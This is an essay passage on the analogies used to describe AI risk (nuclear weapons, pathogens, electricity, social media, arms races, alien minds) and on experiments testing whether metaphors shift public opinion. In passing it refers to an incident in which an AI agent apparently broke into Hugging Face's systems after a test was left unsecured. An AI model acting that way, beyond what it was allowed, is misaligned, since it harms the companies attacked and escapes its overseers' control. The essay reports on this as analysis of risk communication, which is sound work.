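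People also get the history wrong. According to a popular story, Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to keep their graphite results secret, and Germany's bomb project went astray by using heavy water instead. Some writers on AI cite this as proof that secrecy works. But the historian Mark Walker found in German records that a physicist had traced the bad graphite results to impurities and told the army how to make graphite pure enough. The army chose heavy water mainly for economic reasons. Others draw a moral lesson from the bomb's makers that doesn't depend on whether secrecy worked. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* concludes that scientists have a good deal of influence and are responsible for how they use it.

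Another criticism is that people compare AI with the wrong part of the nuclear danger. Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat*, responding to the 2023 extinction statement that ranked AI with nuclear war, proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail, so people may starve far from any explosion. AI could similarly disrupt systems people depend on, by spreading disinformation, increasing polarisation and making it harder to know what is real. The article warns that thinking only of a sudden attack encourages the all-or-nothing attitudes that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

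Nuclear winter is a good comparison for indirect harm, but fewer people know how it works, and those who do will probably think of the bombs that cause it. The article also applies it to disinformation and polarisation, which people already experience, whereas the signatories of the 2023 statement were worried about extinction. Someone could accept nuclear winter as a comparison for those existing harms and still think nuclear war is the better one for loss of control.

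### Pandemics and biological risk

People who compare AI with a pathogen usually mean that it could escape, spread by itself and do harm before anyone reacts. Since covid, many listeners also know that delay makes an exponentially growing problem much worse. The comparison supports strict laboratory precautions and testing before release. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that set precautions for handling dangerous microbes. Al-Ittihad's *نحو معيار أفضل لقياس خطورة الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an opinion piece in an Emirati newspaper, points out that treaties on biological weapons forbid countries to develop or stockpile them as well as to use them. It calls for a public test of the worst that each model can do without its safeguards, and a ban on releasing any model that exceeds a set limit. But the treaty that bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons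 is a discouraging precedent, because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

David Manheim, who has worked on both kinds of risk, argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024) that the differences matter more than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which change slowly and medicine understands fairly well. AI could do harm through computers, courts, elections, markets or power grids, and nobody knows how well most of these would withstand it. Doctors and laboratories also have decades of experience with disease, while many proposed defences against AI are still theoretical. Manheim accepts the statement that covid showed the value of early action, because a listener knows which lesson to apply, but he objects to the general claim that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens, because it leaves out the specifics.

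### Electricity and "normal technology"

The computer scientist Andrew Ng popularised the line that AI is the new electricity. The comparison explains how one technology can affect almost every industry and why that may take decades. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they rearranged their buildings and their workers' jobs around electric power, which took about forty years.

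Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from getting those products adopted, and argue that adoption will be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They favour resilience, which includes stronger defences against attacks and better preparation for surprises. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies or governments because they think this would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power.

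An electric motor has no goals and can't help design its successor, so comparing AI to electricity leaves out the risk of losing control. The comparison may also lead people to underestimate how fast AI will spread, because electrification needed new cables to every building, whereas AI reaches people through the existing internet.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it is for a single event to settle this disagreement. People who fear loss of control can say that electricity never attacked a company on its own initiative. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI failed to secure a test, and that better security is an ordinary remedy. That answer would become less convincing if AI agents kept getting past much stronger defences.

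### Social media

The comparison with social media favours early rules on privacy, competition and the design of products for children, to avoid repeating a mistake. Social media companies offered something useful for free, and hundreds of millions of people came to depend on it before legislators understood the harms. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make the comparison in *Let's not make the same mistakes with AI that we made with social media* (2024) and expect the same problems from AI: advertising, surveillance, content that spreads too fast, users who can't easily leave, and monopoly. The comparison works well for chatbots that keep lonely people talking, because the companies behind them may also profit from holding users' attention.

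The social media comparison is less helpful for misuse and loss of control. A social media company mainly distributes what people write, whereas an AI agent can write a program and run it. The lesson about acting early is useful for both risks, but a rule against addictive design wouldn't stop anyone from breaking into computers. Researchers also disagree about how much social media harms teenagers' mental health. People who cite it as a warning may therefore treat its effects as better understood than they are, as others do with nuclear governance.

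### An arms race

The race comparison is easy to understand because a race has competitors, a finish line and a winner. It captures the pressure on companies and countries that fear falling behind, but it leaves out the possibility that both sides lose or that there is no finish line. Hatz found that scholars generally avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race because most uses of AI aren't weapons. Many prefer "technology race" and keep "arms race" for military AI.

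A race usually favours speed. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warn about this and about the separate danger of talking about a race. Even if no race exists, such talk can make governments distrust each other and tempt developers to neglect safety, which can help start one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh would rather present AI as a shared project that benefits everyone.

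Similarly, around 1960, American politicians demanded more missiles to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead. But avoiding the word "race" won't help if the race is real, because someone who sees two countries racing may have to say so to propose a limit. Ferguson, for example, calls AI the most dangerous arms race in history, then recommends arms control rather than a faster American programme.

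### A new species or an alien mind

In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't noticed because they spoke such good English. A year later, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested thinking of AI as a new digital species. Both comparisons make it easier to imagine an AI system that behaves politely but doesn't reason like a person. They can also explain why a more capable system might be dangerous without hating anyone, since people have driven many animal species to extinction just by using the same land.

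Comparing AI to visiting aliens or a new species favours caution about building anything more capable than people, and some listeners will ask whether a new species deserves protection. But people build AI systems, train them on human writing, can inspect and change their inner workings, and own the data centres that run them, none of which is true of visiting aliens. The species comparison also suggests a drive to survive and reproduce, which evolution gave to animals but an AI system needn't have. A listener may therefore conclude that AI systems will try to take over, though researchers are still trying to find out whether training produces such aims.

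### Can anyone do without analogies?

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), Matthew Barnett accepts that analogies can help explain ideas but objects that people treat them as arguments. He says a vivid picture of aliens passes for a credible model of how AI will behave, when nobody has such a model. Choosing a different analogy can also reverse the conclusion. Like AI, dogs are a product of human selection, and most of them are friendly, so "AI is like a dog" would be reassuring. That analogy is no better supported than "AI is like an alien", and choosing between them requires evidence about AI systems and how companies train them.

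Barnett's objection applies to sceptics as much as to people who are worried about AI. Someone who calls a chatbot a stochastic parrot has compared it to a mimic, but still has to show that it lacks the ability in question. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the history of electricity, though they also provide evidence about how slowly people adopt AI. In an earlier essay, they compared trying to make an AI model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Critics of one analogy often propose another. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* sets aside the usual comparison between advanced AI and nuclear weapons and recommends earlier information technologies as a better guide.

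The strongest reply to Barnett is that nobody can reason about something new without starting from something known. Even "AI runs on computer chips" makes people think of other things that run on chips, such as phones and washing machines, and some of what they know about those will mislead them. If every description depends on earlier experience, people can't give up analogies and can only choose how carefully to use them.

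The reply is convincing about where ideas come from, but it doesn't make an analogy evidence. A doctor may suspect a disease because a patient reminds her of an earlier patient, but she still orders a test before treating it. Similarly, a comparison with chemical companies, some of which have hidden accidents, can suggest that AI companies might do the same, but only information about AI companies can show whether they do.

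Even Manheim accepts one use of comparisons in explaining AI to newcomers. A speaker might say that society benefits when millions of hobbyists invent programming languages, but not when they experiment with new viruses or ways of enriching uranium. She can then explain why she thinks AI belongs with the viruses and uranium. Her listeners then have familiar cases to think with and a reason they can dispute.

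## Do metaphors change beliefs and policy support?

People can hear AI compared to nuclear weapons or electricity without changing their minds about any law. Researchers test whether metaphors change opinions by randomly assigning people to read versions of a text that differ only in the metaphor, then asking everyone the same questions. The best-known experiments are about crime, and psychologists disagree about what they show.

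### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real virus or a real wild animal. For the virus, people wanted to find the source and stop the spread with vaccines, hygiene and education. For the animal, they wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. If readers reason the same way about crime, calling it a virus should lead them to want to treat its causes, such as poverty and poor schools, while calling it a beast should lead them to want more police and prisons.

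In the first experiment, 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and the rest read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Two coders, who didn't know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement and social reform. Of the students who gave a usable answer, 74% of those who read about a beast favoured enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus.

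A second experiment, with 253 American adults online, changed only one word of the report, calling crime either a "beast" or a "virus" ravaging the city. Law enforcement measures were proposed by 71% of those who read "beast" and 54% of those who read "virus". When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, most participants chose the crime statistics and only 7% chose the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that metaphors influence people covertly. This is plausible, though people who have seen only one version can't easily tell how the other word would have affected them.

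The word "beast" seems to affect support for enforcement only when readers apply it to crime. To test whether the word alone has an effect by making people think of hunting and cages, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked another group for a synonym of "beast" or "virus", then gave them a report that contained neither word. About 64% favoured enforcement whichever word they had been given.

Metaphors also affected what people wanted to find out. Given four topics to investigate, 40% of those who read crime described as a beast chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of those who read it described as a virus. A small initial effect could grow as people look for information that fits the metaphor and find more reasons to believe it. But when the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first, it made no significant difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a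 metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next. If so, comparing AI to nuclear weapons would influence people more in a headline than at the end of a speech.

Changing the metaphor shifted support for enforcement by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans differed from everyone else by only about eight points. The metaphors did not seem to affect Republicans, but the two experiments that found this included only 85 Republicans.

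### Four experiments that found no effect

People might give up the remedy a metaphor suggests once they see the alternatives. To test this, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) asked participants in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* to choose from a list, and reported that the metaphor still influenced them. The full list had five measures: more street patrols, longer prison sentences, better schools and after-school programmes, welfare and jobs, and neighbourhood watch schemes with more community outreach. They counted patrols, prison and neighbourhood watch as enforcement.

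*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) identifies three weaknesses in this work. No participants read a version without a metaphor, so it was unclear whether "beast" made people tougher or "virus" made them gentler. Participants also weren't asked for their preferences before reading, so it was unclear whether anyone had changed their mind. Finally, the rest of the text they read contained phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which suit both a beast and a virus and may have kept readers thinking about the metaphor.

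They ran four experiments to deal with these problems, adding a version that called crime a "problem" and versions without the supporting phrases. Participants ranked the five measures, and their score was the number of enforcement measures among their top two. In the first two experiments, participants ranked the measures both before and after reading. Reading about crime increased their support for enforcement whichever word they saw. The average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among 253 Dutch participants and from 0.75 to 1.15 among 259 Americans.

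The early ranking might have fixed people's answers in advance, so Steen and colleagues dropped it for a third experiment with 252 Americans. The metaphor still had no effect. They then calculated that they needed at least 967 people for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, and analysed responses from 1,026. The average scores were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Removing the supporting phrases made no difference either.

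### What the disagreement turns on

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the meaning of neighbourhood watch had changed. They had earlier asked 35 people to rate each measure from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), and neighbourhood watch averaged 59. In 2014, it averaged 37 among 242 people. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that news about race and policing may have changed how people saw such measures. The 2014 raters also matched neighbourhood watch with the virus metaphor more often than with the beast metaphor.

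They then combined part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own, 876 people in total, and looked only at each person's first choice. The direction of the effect depended on how they classified one ambiguous measure, neighbourhood watch. When they counted it as reform, 34.0% of those who read about a beast chose enforcement, against 29.6% of those who read about a virus. When they counted it as enforcement, reading about a virus appeared to make people more likely to choose enforcement.

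The new classification is reasonable, because independent raters supplied it, but it would be more convincing if it had been fixed in advance rather than adopted in response to a null result. The effect is also fragile. The simple difference between 34.0% and 29.6% isn't statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 16% of the time. Thibodeau and Boroditsky got a significant result from a model that adjusted for characteristics such as age, sex and party. Most of the difference came from neighbourhood watch, which was chosen by 32% of the virus group and 20% of the beast group. Welfare and jobs, which raters thought the most reform-minded measure, was if anything more popular with the beast group (24% against 18%).

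The two teams also disagree about the neutral version. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that "problem" makes crime sound much less severe than "beast" or "virus" does (58 out of 100, compared with about 79), so the versions differ in severity as well as in metaphor. This is a good reason not to treat "problem" as a baseline, but it doesn't explain why "beast" and "virus" did not differ from each other.

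To avoid the argument about neighbourhood watch, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked another 521 people to choose between only two measures, street patrols and better schools. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of the beast group and 53.4% of the virus group. They tested whether more than half of all choices fitted the metaphor, and the result was just significant (p = .039). Comparing the two percentages directly gives a p of about .08, which is only suggestive.

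| Experiment | People analysed | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own suggestions, metaphor repeated | 455 | 74% | 56% | Thibodeau and Boroditsky |
| Own suggestions, one word | 246 | 71% | 54% | Thibodeau and Boroditsky |
| Topic to investigate, metaphor first | 178 | 40% | 22% | Thibodeau and Boroditsky |
| Topic to investigate, metaphor last | 172 | 31% | 36% | Thibodeau and Boroditsky |
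| First choice of five measures, neighbourhood watch counted as enforcement | 697 | 53% | 55% | Steen and colleagues |
| Choice of two measures | 521 | 61% | 53% | Thibodeau and Boroditsky |

Thibodeau and Boroditsky now estimate the effect at five to seven percentage points, compared with a gap of 10 to 20 points between Republicans and other people. In 2011 they said that a metaphor could matter more than party. They point out that they chose their materials to test a single word, not to produce the largest possible effect, and that real speakers repeat and extend their metaphors.

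Steen and colleagues never repeated the original open question, which produced the strongest result in the table. Christmann and Göhring (2016) repeated it with 115 people, mostly students, in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*. About a quarter of the participants suggested enforcement and reform equally. With those answers excluded, the beast group favoured enforcement significantly more often, but only on a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone (p = .034). When Christmann and Göhring split the mixed answers between the two categories, as in the original study, the difference was no longer significant.

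Metaphors probably affect what people want done about crime, but much less than the 2011 figures suggest. They may have more effect on which remedy people think of than on which one they prefer from a list. Voters have to think of remedies themselves when they chat about AI with a neighbour, but they can choose from the options given when they answer a pollster or decide between two candidates' plans.

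### Metaphors against plain language

Researchers have also pooled the results of many experiments on whether metaphors persuade people better than literal wording. Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022), in *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, summarise three of these meta-analyses, including one of political metaphors by Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019). On average, metaphors made messages slightly more persuasive, but the effects varied considerably between experiments. Some metaphors had no effect, and a few made a text less persuasive.

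Psychologists conventionally call an effect small when it is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If a metaphor had an effect this size, about 58% of its readers would be more persuaded than the average reader of the literal version, compared with 50% if it had no effect. On a question that otherwise divides people equally, this would shift opinion by roughly eight points. That could decide a close referendum, but most individuals would give the same answer either way. Christian Burgers worked on both the 2019 meta-analysis and the experiments that found no effect of the crime metaphors, so he is unlikely to have been set on finding that metaphors work.

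The variation matters as much as the average, because a speaker has to pick a particular metaphor. Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) compared war and race metaphors, which are also common in talk about AI. Americans read a short news article that described efforts to reduce carbon emissions as either a war or a race. Those who read about a war saw climate change as more urgent and risky, and said they were more willing to change their own behaviour. The enemy in that war was emissions, but when people talk about a war or a race over AI, the opponent is usually China. A greater sense of urgency might then make them want to build AI faster.

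Ahrens and colleagues tested whether a fresh metaphor works better than a familiar one. They wrote a fictional newspaper column urging the United Nations to send troops to stop a conflict between two invented countries. Depending on the version, the whole region would be "trapped" (a conventional metaphor), "entangled" (a newer metaphor) or "involved" (literal wording) in war. In the first of three experiments, with 331 people, agreement with sending troops averaged 5.65 out of 7 for the conventional metaphors, 5.36 for the new ones and 5.27 for the literal wording.

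New metaphors worked mainly by improving readers' opinion of the text. In the first experiment, readers thought the column with new metaphors was better written and more believable than the literal one, and those who thought well of the column tended to favour the policy. When another 909 people read a shorter column, this link disappeared. Instead, readers who noticed the novelty tended to enjoy the column more and, through that, to support the policy. If the same is true of AI metaphors, "like nuclear weapons" may have become less persuasive through repetition. However, the metaphors tested were single words in a column about a war, which are very different from an analogy meant to guide how people think about a technology.

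### Describing AI as if it were a person

Journalists often write that an AI model thinks, decides or hallucinates, and these metaphors are so common that people barely notice them. Critics say this anthropomorphic language leads readers to overestimate what AI can do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this claim. They collected 900 responses from people in the United States between January and May 2026, and analysed the 815 from people who passed a reading test.

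Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Some read about large language models and others about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as Netflix. Hou and colleagues had rewritten each set of excerpts in two versions with the same facts. One version said that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understood "the mechanisms behind them".

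The questions were about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues calculated 13 measures of opinion from the answers.

A non-significant result on a standard test doesn't show that there is no effect, so Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the results are five times as probable if the wording makes no difference as if it does.

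For both technologies together, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, which asked whether AI will match human teachers. Readers of the two versions did not appear to differ in how responsible they held companies for harm, although one of the wording changes might have been expected to make a difference. The anthropomorphic excerpts described recommendation systems as influencing what people buy, while the plainer ones said that companies use the systems to influence people, which could have led readers to hold companies more responsible.

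The evidence about language models alone is weaker. The results favoured no effect on seven measures, were inconclusive on five, including loss of control, and weakly favoured an effect on one. So the experiment makes it unlikely that anthropomorphic wording has large immediate effects on most opinions, but it provides little evidence about whether calling a chatbot a thinker makes people more afraid of losing control of it.

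Hou and colleagues also tested whether reading anything for half an hour could change these opinions. They had another 97 people read three unedited articles about catastrophic risks, which they called the "Doomsday" packet. Afterwards, these readers thought worse of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). Even with this packet, there was no clear evidence that opinions about loss of control changed.

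This part of the analysis had no control group and compared people only with themselves before reading. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after, so some of the apparent change could come from the questions. The result on AI's effect on society is too strong to dismiss in that way. Hou and colleagues conclude that people may respond more to the substance of a text than to its style. This is plausible, but one excerpt in the packet makes a famous comparison, warning that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The results don't show how much of the change came from that comparison and how much from the arguments around it.

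Before and after reading, participants also described a picture of someone talking to a chatbot, and a language model counted how often they wrote about the chatbot as if it were human. The Doomsday readers did this more often after reading. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor is only 2.7, and elsewhere in the paper they call a slightly larger one (2.9) weak. The two wordings made no clear difference to how people wrote.

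Most participants had presumably been reading for years that AI thinks and learns, and the brain was already one of the public's favourite metaphors for AI in the survey by Cheng and colleagues. Reading a few more pages of the same language, or a few pages without it, may not be enough to change a view they already held. Hou and colleagues accept that repeated exposure could have effects their experiment missed. An unfamiliar comparison might also have more influence than one people already take for granted.

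### One-sided messages about AI

Several other experiments on AI that seem to be about metaphors actually compare different claims. In a test of a metaphor, every group gets the same facts in different words. If one group reads about benefits and another about dangers, any difference in their responses could come from the information rather than the wording.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested a "social progress" frame and a "Pandora's box" frame on 1,936 US adults in March 2020, well before ChatGPT was released. One group read that some people say AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that some people say it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Neither statement mentioned Pandora or her box. A third group read both statements, and a fourth read neither.

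Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.59 after the hopeful statement, 2.41 after the warning, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. The only significant difference was a small one between the hopeful statement and the warning, so neither statement measurably changed support compared with no statement.

The same experiment also varied pictures, which came closer to testing a comparison. Some participants saw a Terminator robot, the logo of the film's murderous computer network, and Ultron, a villainous AI from a Marvel film. Others saw the virtual assistants Siri and Alexa, friendly household robots, or no picture. The pictures had no significant effect by themselves. Support was lowest (2.22) when the warning appeared with the film villains, and highest (2.70) when the hopeful statement appeared with Siri and Alexa. In the crime experiments, "beast" had no effect unless readers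 applied it to crime. Similarly, a picture of the Terminator may have an effect only when the text explains what to conclude from it. The experiment did not test text that uses the Terminator to ridicule people's fears, as politicians often do.

One-sided information about a narrower subject had more consistent effects. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested positive and negative messages about AI's effect on the environment on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. The positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidising AI-enabled technology, and the negative ones did the reverse. Whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist made little difference. The effects may have been more consistent because people had fewer settled opinions about AI's environmental effects than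 about AI as a whole.

The LessWrong post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an honours project, led by Tabi Ward, that tested stories about harms such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition and chemical weapons. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, read about either one victim or the number of people affected. Every story increased concern, and those about one victim increased it slightly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The post also recommends "compelling analogies", but the experiment didn't include any.

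### A direct test of rival comparisons

None of these experiments tested whether people told that "AI is like nuclear weapons" want governments to do different things from people told that "AI is like electricity". Such a test wouldn't be hard to run, and the crime dispute shows which mistakes to avoid.

Suppose researchers write a short, factual article about AI in five versions. One opens by comparing AI to nuclear weapons and another by comparing it to electricity. A third makes the main claims of the nuclear comparison in plain words: that AI could kill very many people, that states are racing to build it, and that inspectors could enforce an agreement. A fourth does the same for electricity. The fifth has neither a comparison nor any of these claims. If the nuclear comparison changes opinions more than the same claims in plain words, the comparison itself accounts for part of the change.

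The researchers would need to ask about remedies that fit one comparison better than another, such as international inspections, limits on chip sales, ordinary product standards and public investment. Before collecting any results, they should ask a separate group which remedies fit which comparison and publish the answers, to prevent another argument like the one over how to classify neighbourhood watch. They should also let participants suggest remedies in their own words before seeing the list, and check what participants know about nuclear inspections and the history of electricity. They could also describe a few incidents and ask which were misuse and which were loss of control, since a comparison might win support for a policy while leaving people more confused about the risks.

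The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 56%, researchers need about 1,080 people in each group, or 5,400 in total for five versions. Detecting a three-point shift would take about 4,350 people in each group. With around 260 in each group, as in the last crime experiment, researchers would miss a real six-point effect more than two-thirds of the time.

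### From one reading to a public debate

Even a well-designed experiment would measure opinions under unusual conditions. Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 to read several pages and excluded anyone who failed a test on the reading. Most comparisons about AI get far less attention, which is a reason to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory.

Participants in an experiment meet the metaphor once, while voters may hear the same comparison for years. Repetition could strengthen its effect, particularly if people go on to look for information that fits it, or it could make the comparison so familiar that people stop thinking about it. We can't tell which from experiments with a single reading. The effect may also depend on the topic. Steen and colleagues suggest that their participants understood crime well enough not to need a metaphor. People know less about AI, so a comparison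 could influence them more, provided they understand what AI is being compared to.

Effects can also fade. The politicians' statements in Battiston and colleagues' experiment had lost their effect after about two months. The crime experiments and the experiment on anthropomorphic language measured opinions in the same session as the reading, so they don't show whether the effects last. A metaphor's effect might last longer than that of a politician's statement because a metaphor is easier to remember, but in the crime experiments, people who could recall the metaphor were no more likely to follow it than people who had forgotten it.

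Real audiences also hear opposing messages. Chong and Druckman (2007) argued that a frame that shifts opinion when people hear it alone can lose its effect when they also hear an opposing one. Bingaman and colleagues set out to test this on AI but couldn't confirm it, because each statement had so little effect on its own that there was little to cancel. People who read both statements ended up close to those who read neither, which is compatible with the idea.

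A hypothetical example shows how much competition between comparisons could matter. Suppose that hearing only the nuclear comparison raises support for strict rules by six points, hearing only the electricity comparison lowers it by six points, and hearing both leaves it unchanged. If 30% of the public hear only the nuclear comparison, 20% hear only the electricity one, and the rest hear both or neither, overall support rises by 0.6 points. If half the public heard the nuclear comparison and nobody heard the electricity one, support would rise by three points. The effect of a comparison on public opinion may therefore depend less on its wording than on whether anyone with a large audience offers a different one.

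## Does careful explanation improve public understanding?

A message can persuade people to support strict rules on AI without teaching them anything about AI. A message that helps them understand AI lets them work out things it never mentioned, including reasons to reject what the speaker wants. For example, a listener who learns how inspectors track plutonium may become less keen on an inspection agency for AI, because she can see that nobody can track a copied file in the same way.

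### How researchers measure understanding

One way to test whether readers have understood an explanation is to ask about a case it doesn't cover. Suppose a leaflet explains that some police forces use software to predict where crime will happen, and that the software learns from records of past arrests. Researchers could ask what the software would predict for a district that the police have rarely patrolled. A reader who has understood the leaflet can work out that the software would predict little crime there, however much there was. This question is harder than asking what the software learns from, which a reader can answer by remembering one sentence. Asking readers how well they understand the leaflet would measure only their confidence.

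In *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts*, Donnelly and McDaniel ran four experiments comparing literal lessons with lessons built on an analogy. Their multiple-choice questions tested both basic details and inferences. The distinction matters because an analogy is supposed to help with inferences.

Large surveys often use a quicker method, asking people how much they agree with statements such as "Algorithms can't be biased". But someone who has just read that algorithms can be biased may reject the statement either because she now understands how bias arises or because she trusts the writer, and her answer doesn't show which.

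### The FrameWorks project

Most of the survey evidence in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is of this last kind. The institute is a non-profit that advises campaigners on how to explain social issues, and its guide recommends ways of talking about AI. According to the methods supplement, about 8,250 people in the United States took part in the research.

| Stage | People | Dates given | What they read |
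|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, first round | 50 | December 2022 | Seven metaphors |
| Pilot survey | 250 | None | Five definitions of AI |
| Three survey experiments | 1,557, 2,931 and 3,379 | July 2022 to March 2023 | 6, 12 and 14 messages |
| Focus groups | 36 | August 2023 | Definitions, values and examples |
| Interviews, second round | 50 | August 2024 | Six texts about power and people's role in AI |

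In the project's first phase, reported in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*, Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues (2021) interviewed 11 researchers and advocates to decide what the public ought to know, then spent two hours with each of 25 members of the public to find out what they thought. People used "AI" for any impressive new device, and they thought of Alexa and Fitbit more readily than robots taking over the world. They blamed harm on glitches or ill-intentioned users. The researchers and advocates wanted the public to understand that software that predicts crime, child abuse or illness can repeat the injustices recorded in its data.

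In the pilot survey, 250 people rated nine statements about AI, read one of five definitions, and rated the statements again. All five definitions described AI as a way of processing large amounts of data, mostly to find patterns, and one added that it has no awareness or consciousness. After reading, 21% said their understanding of AI had changed. Answers to the nine statements also improved on average. But everyone read a definition, so part of the improvement could have come from seeing the same statements twice.

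The first interviews tested seven metaphors for how AI handles bias. Three were about making something bigger (an amplifier, steroids and a telescope), three were about prediction (guessing the plot of a film, a credit score and a rigged game), and the last was a woodworking saw that cuts a groove further and further off course if its user sets it up badly. Only the amplifier was used again in the surveys as a metaphor for AI, although two messages about American society reused the word "rigged". The surveys added a shredder that tears up data and tapes it together again, the saying "garbage in, garbage out", an echo, and mining for data. FrameWorks Institute ultimately recommended saying that AI echoes society's biases, and amplifies them because it works so fast and on such a large scale.

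The table gives every effect size in the FrameWorks Institute's supplement. Each is the percentage change in agreement compared with a control group. "Marginal" means chance alone would produce a difference that large 5% to 10% of the time.

| Message | Belief | Change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage in, garbage out (two versions) | AI is unbiased | −2.99 and −3.23 | See below |
| Garbage in, garbage out (two versions) | Biased AI, or biased generative AI, causes harm | +2.75, +3.18, +3.24 and +7.24 | See below |
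| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.42 and −6.23 | One significant, one marginal |
| Echo | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75 | No |
| Echo, with a passage on power | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50 | Yes |
| Amplification | AI is unbiased | −3.99 | Yes |
| Amplification | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57 | Marginal |

Of the six "garbage in, garbage out" results, two were significant and two were marginal. The institute converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 100. If the changes are points on that scale, even the largest is less than half the step from "somewhat agree" to "agree" on the seven-point scale that participants used.

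### How far to trust the results

The control group read nothing, while everyone else had to keep a short message on the screen for at least 30 seconds. Most of these messages said that AI can be biased or cause harm. Participants then said whether they agreed that AI can be biased and cause harm. A plain statement of the same facts might have worked just as well, so the results don't show that the echo or amplifier analogy added anything.

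The echo results suggest that the metaphor added little. The echo message had no significant effect by itself. The version that worked also included the claim that powerful people have most of the control and that AI serves their interests, and this claim alone may have produced the change. In the third survey, the echo and amplifier messages differed by little more than the verb, so adding a version with an ordinary word such as "repeated" would have shown whether either metaphor mattered.

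FrameWorks Institute also made many comparisons. Its three surveys tested 32 messages using five sets of questions, on bias, policies, whether society can reduce bias, the importance of the issue, and misconceptions about AI. Comparing every message with the control group on every set gives 160 tests. If no message had any effect, about eight of those tests would come out significant by chance. The institute published figures only in support of its recommendations, which makes it less reassuring that the published effects all go in the direction it wanted. Each group also had only about 225 people, too few to detect small effects reliably.

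None of the 12 published effects is about support for a policy, though the surveys asked about at least eight policies. Yet FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit based on the research, told campaigners in August that talking about power "increases support for regulation and oversight". In the interviews, people who read about power did think of more collective remedies, such as regulating the industry. That is a promising sign, but it needed to be confirmed in the surveys.

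FrameWorks Institute says its researchers chose the survey messages after the interviews and focus groups, but according to its own dates, the surveys began five months before the first interviews and ended five months before the focus groups. A one-year error in the survey dates would explain this. If the surveys ran from July 2023 to March 2024, the first survey would come just before the focus groups, which is the order the supplement describes elsewhere.

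Even going by the later dates, the surveys ended before people commonly used AI agents that work for hours without supervision. The institute recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, which suits the predictive software the project set out to explain in 2021. The August version adds that AI uses the patterns to make predictions or support decisions. A reader who learned either definition would not expect an AI system to write a program, run it and break into another company's computers.

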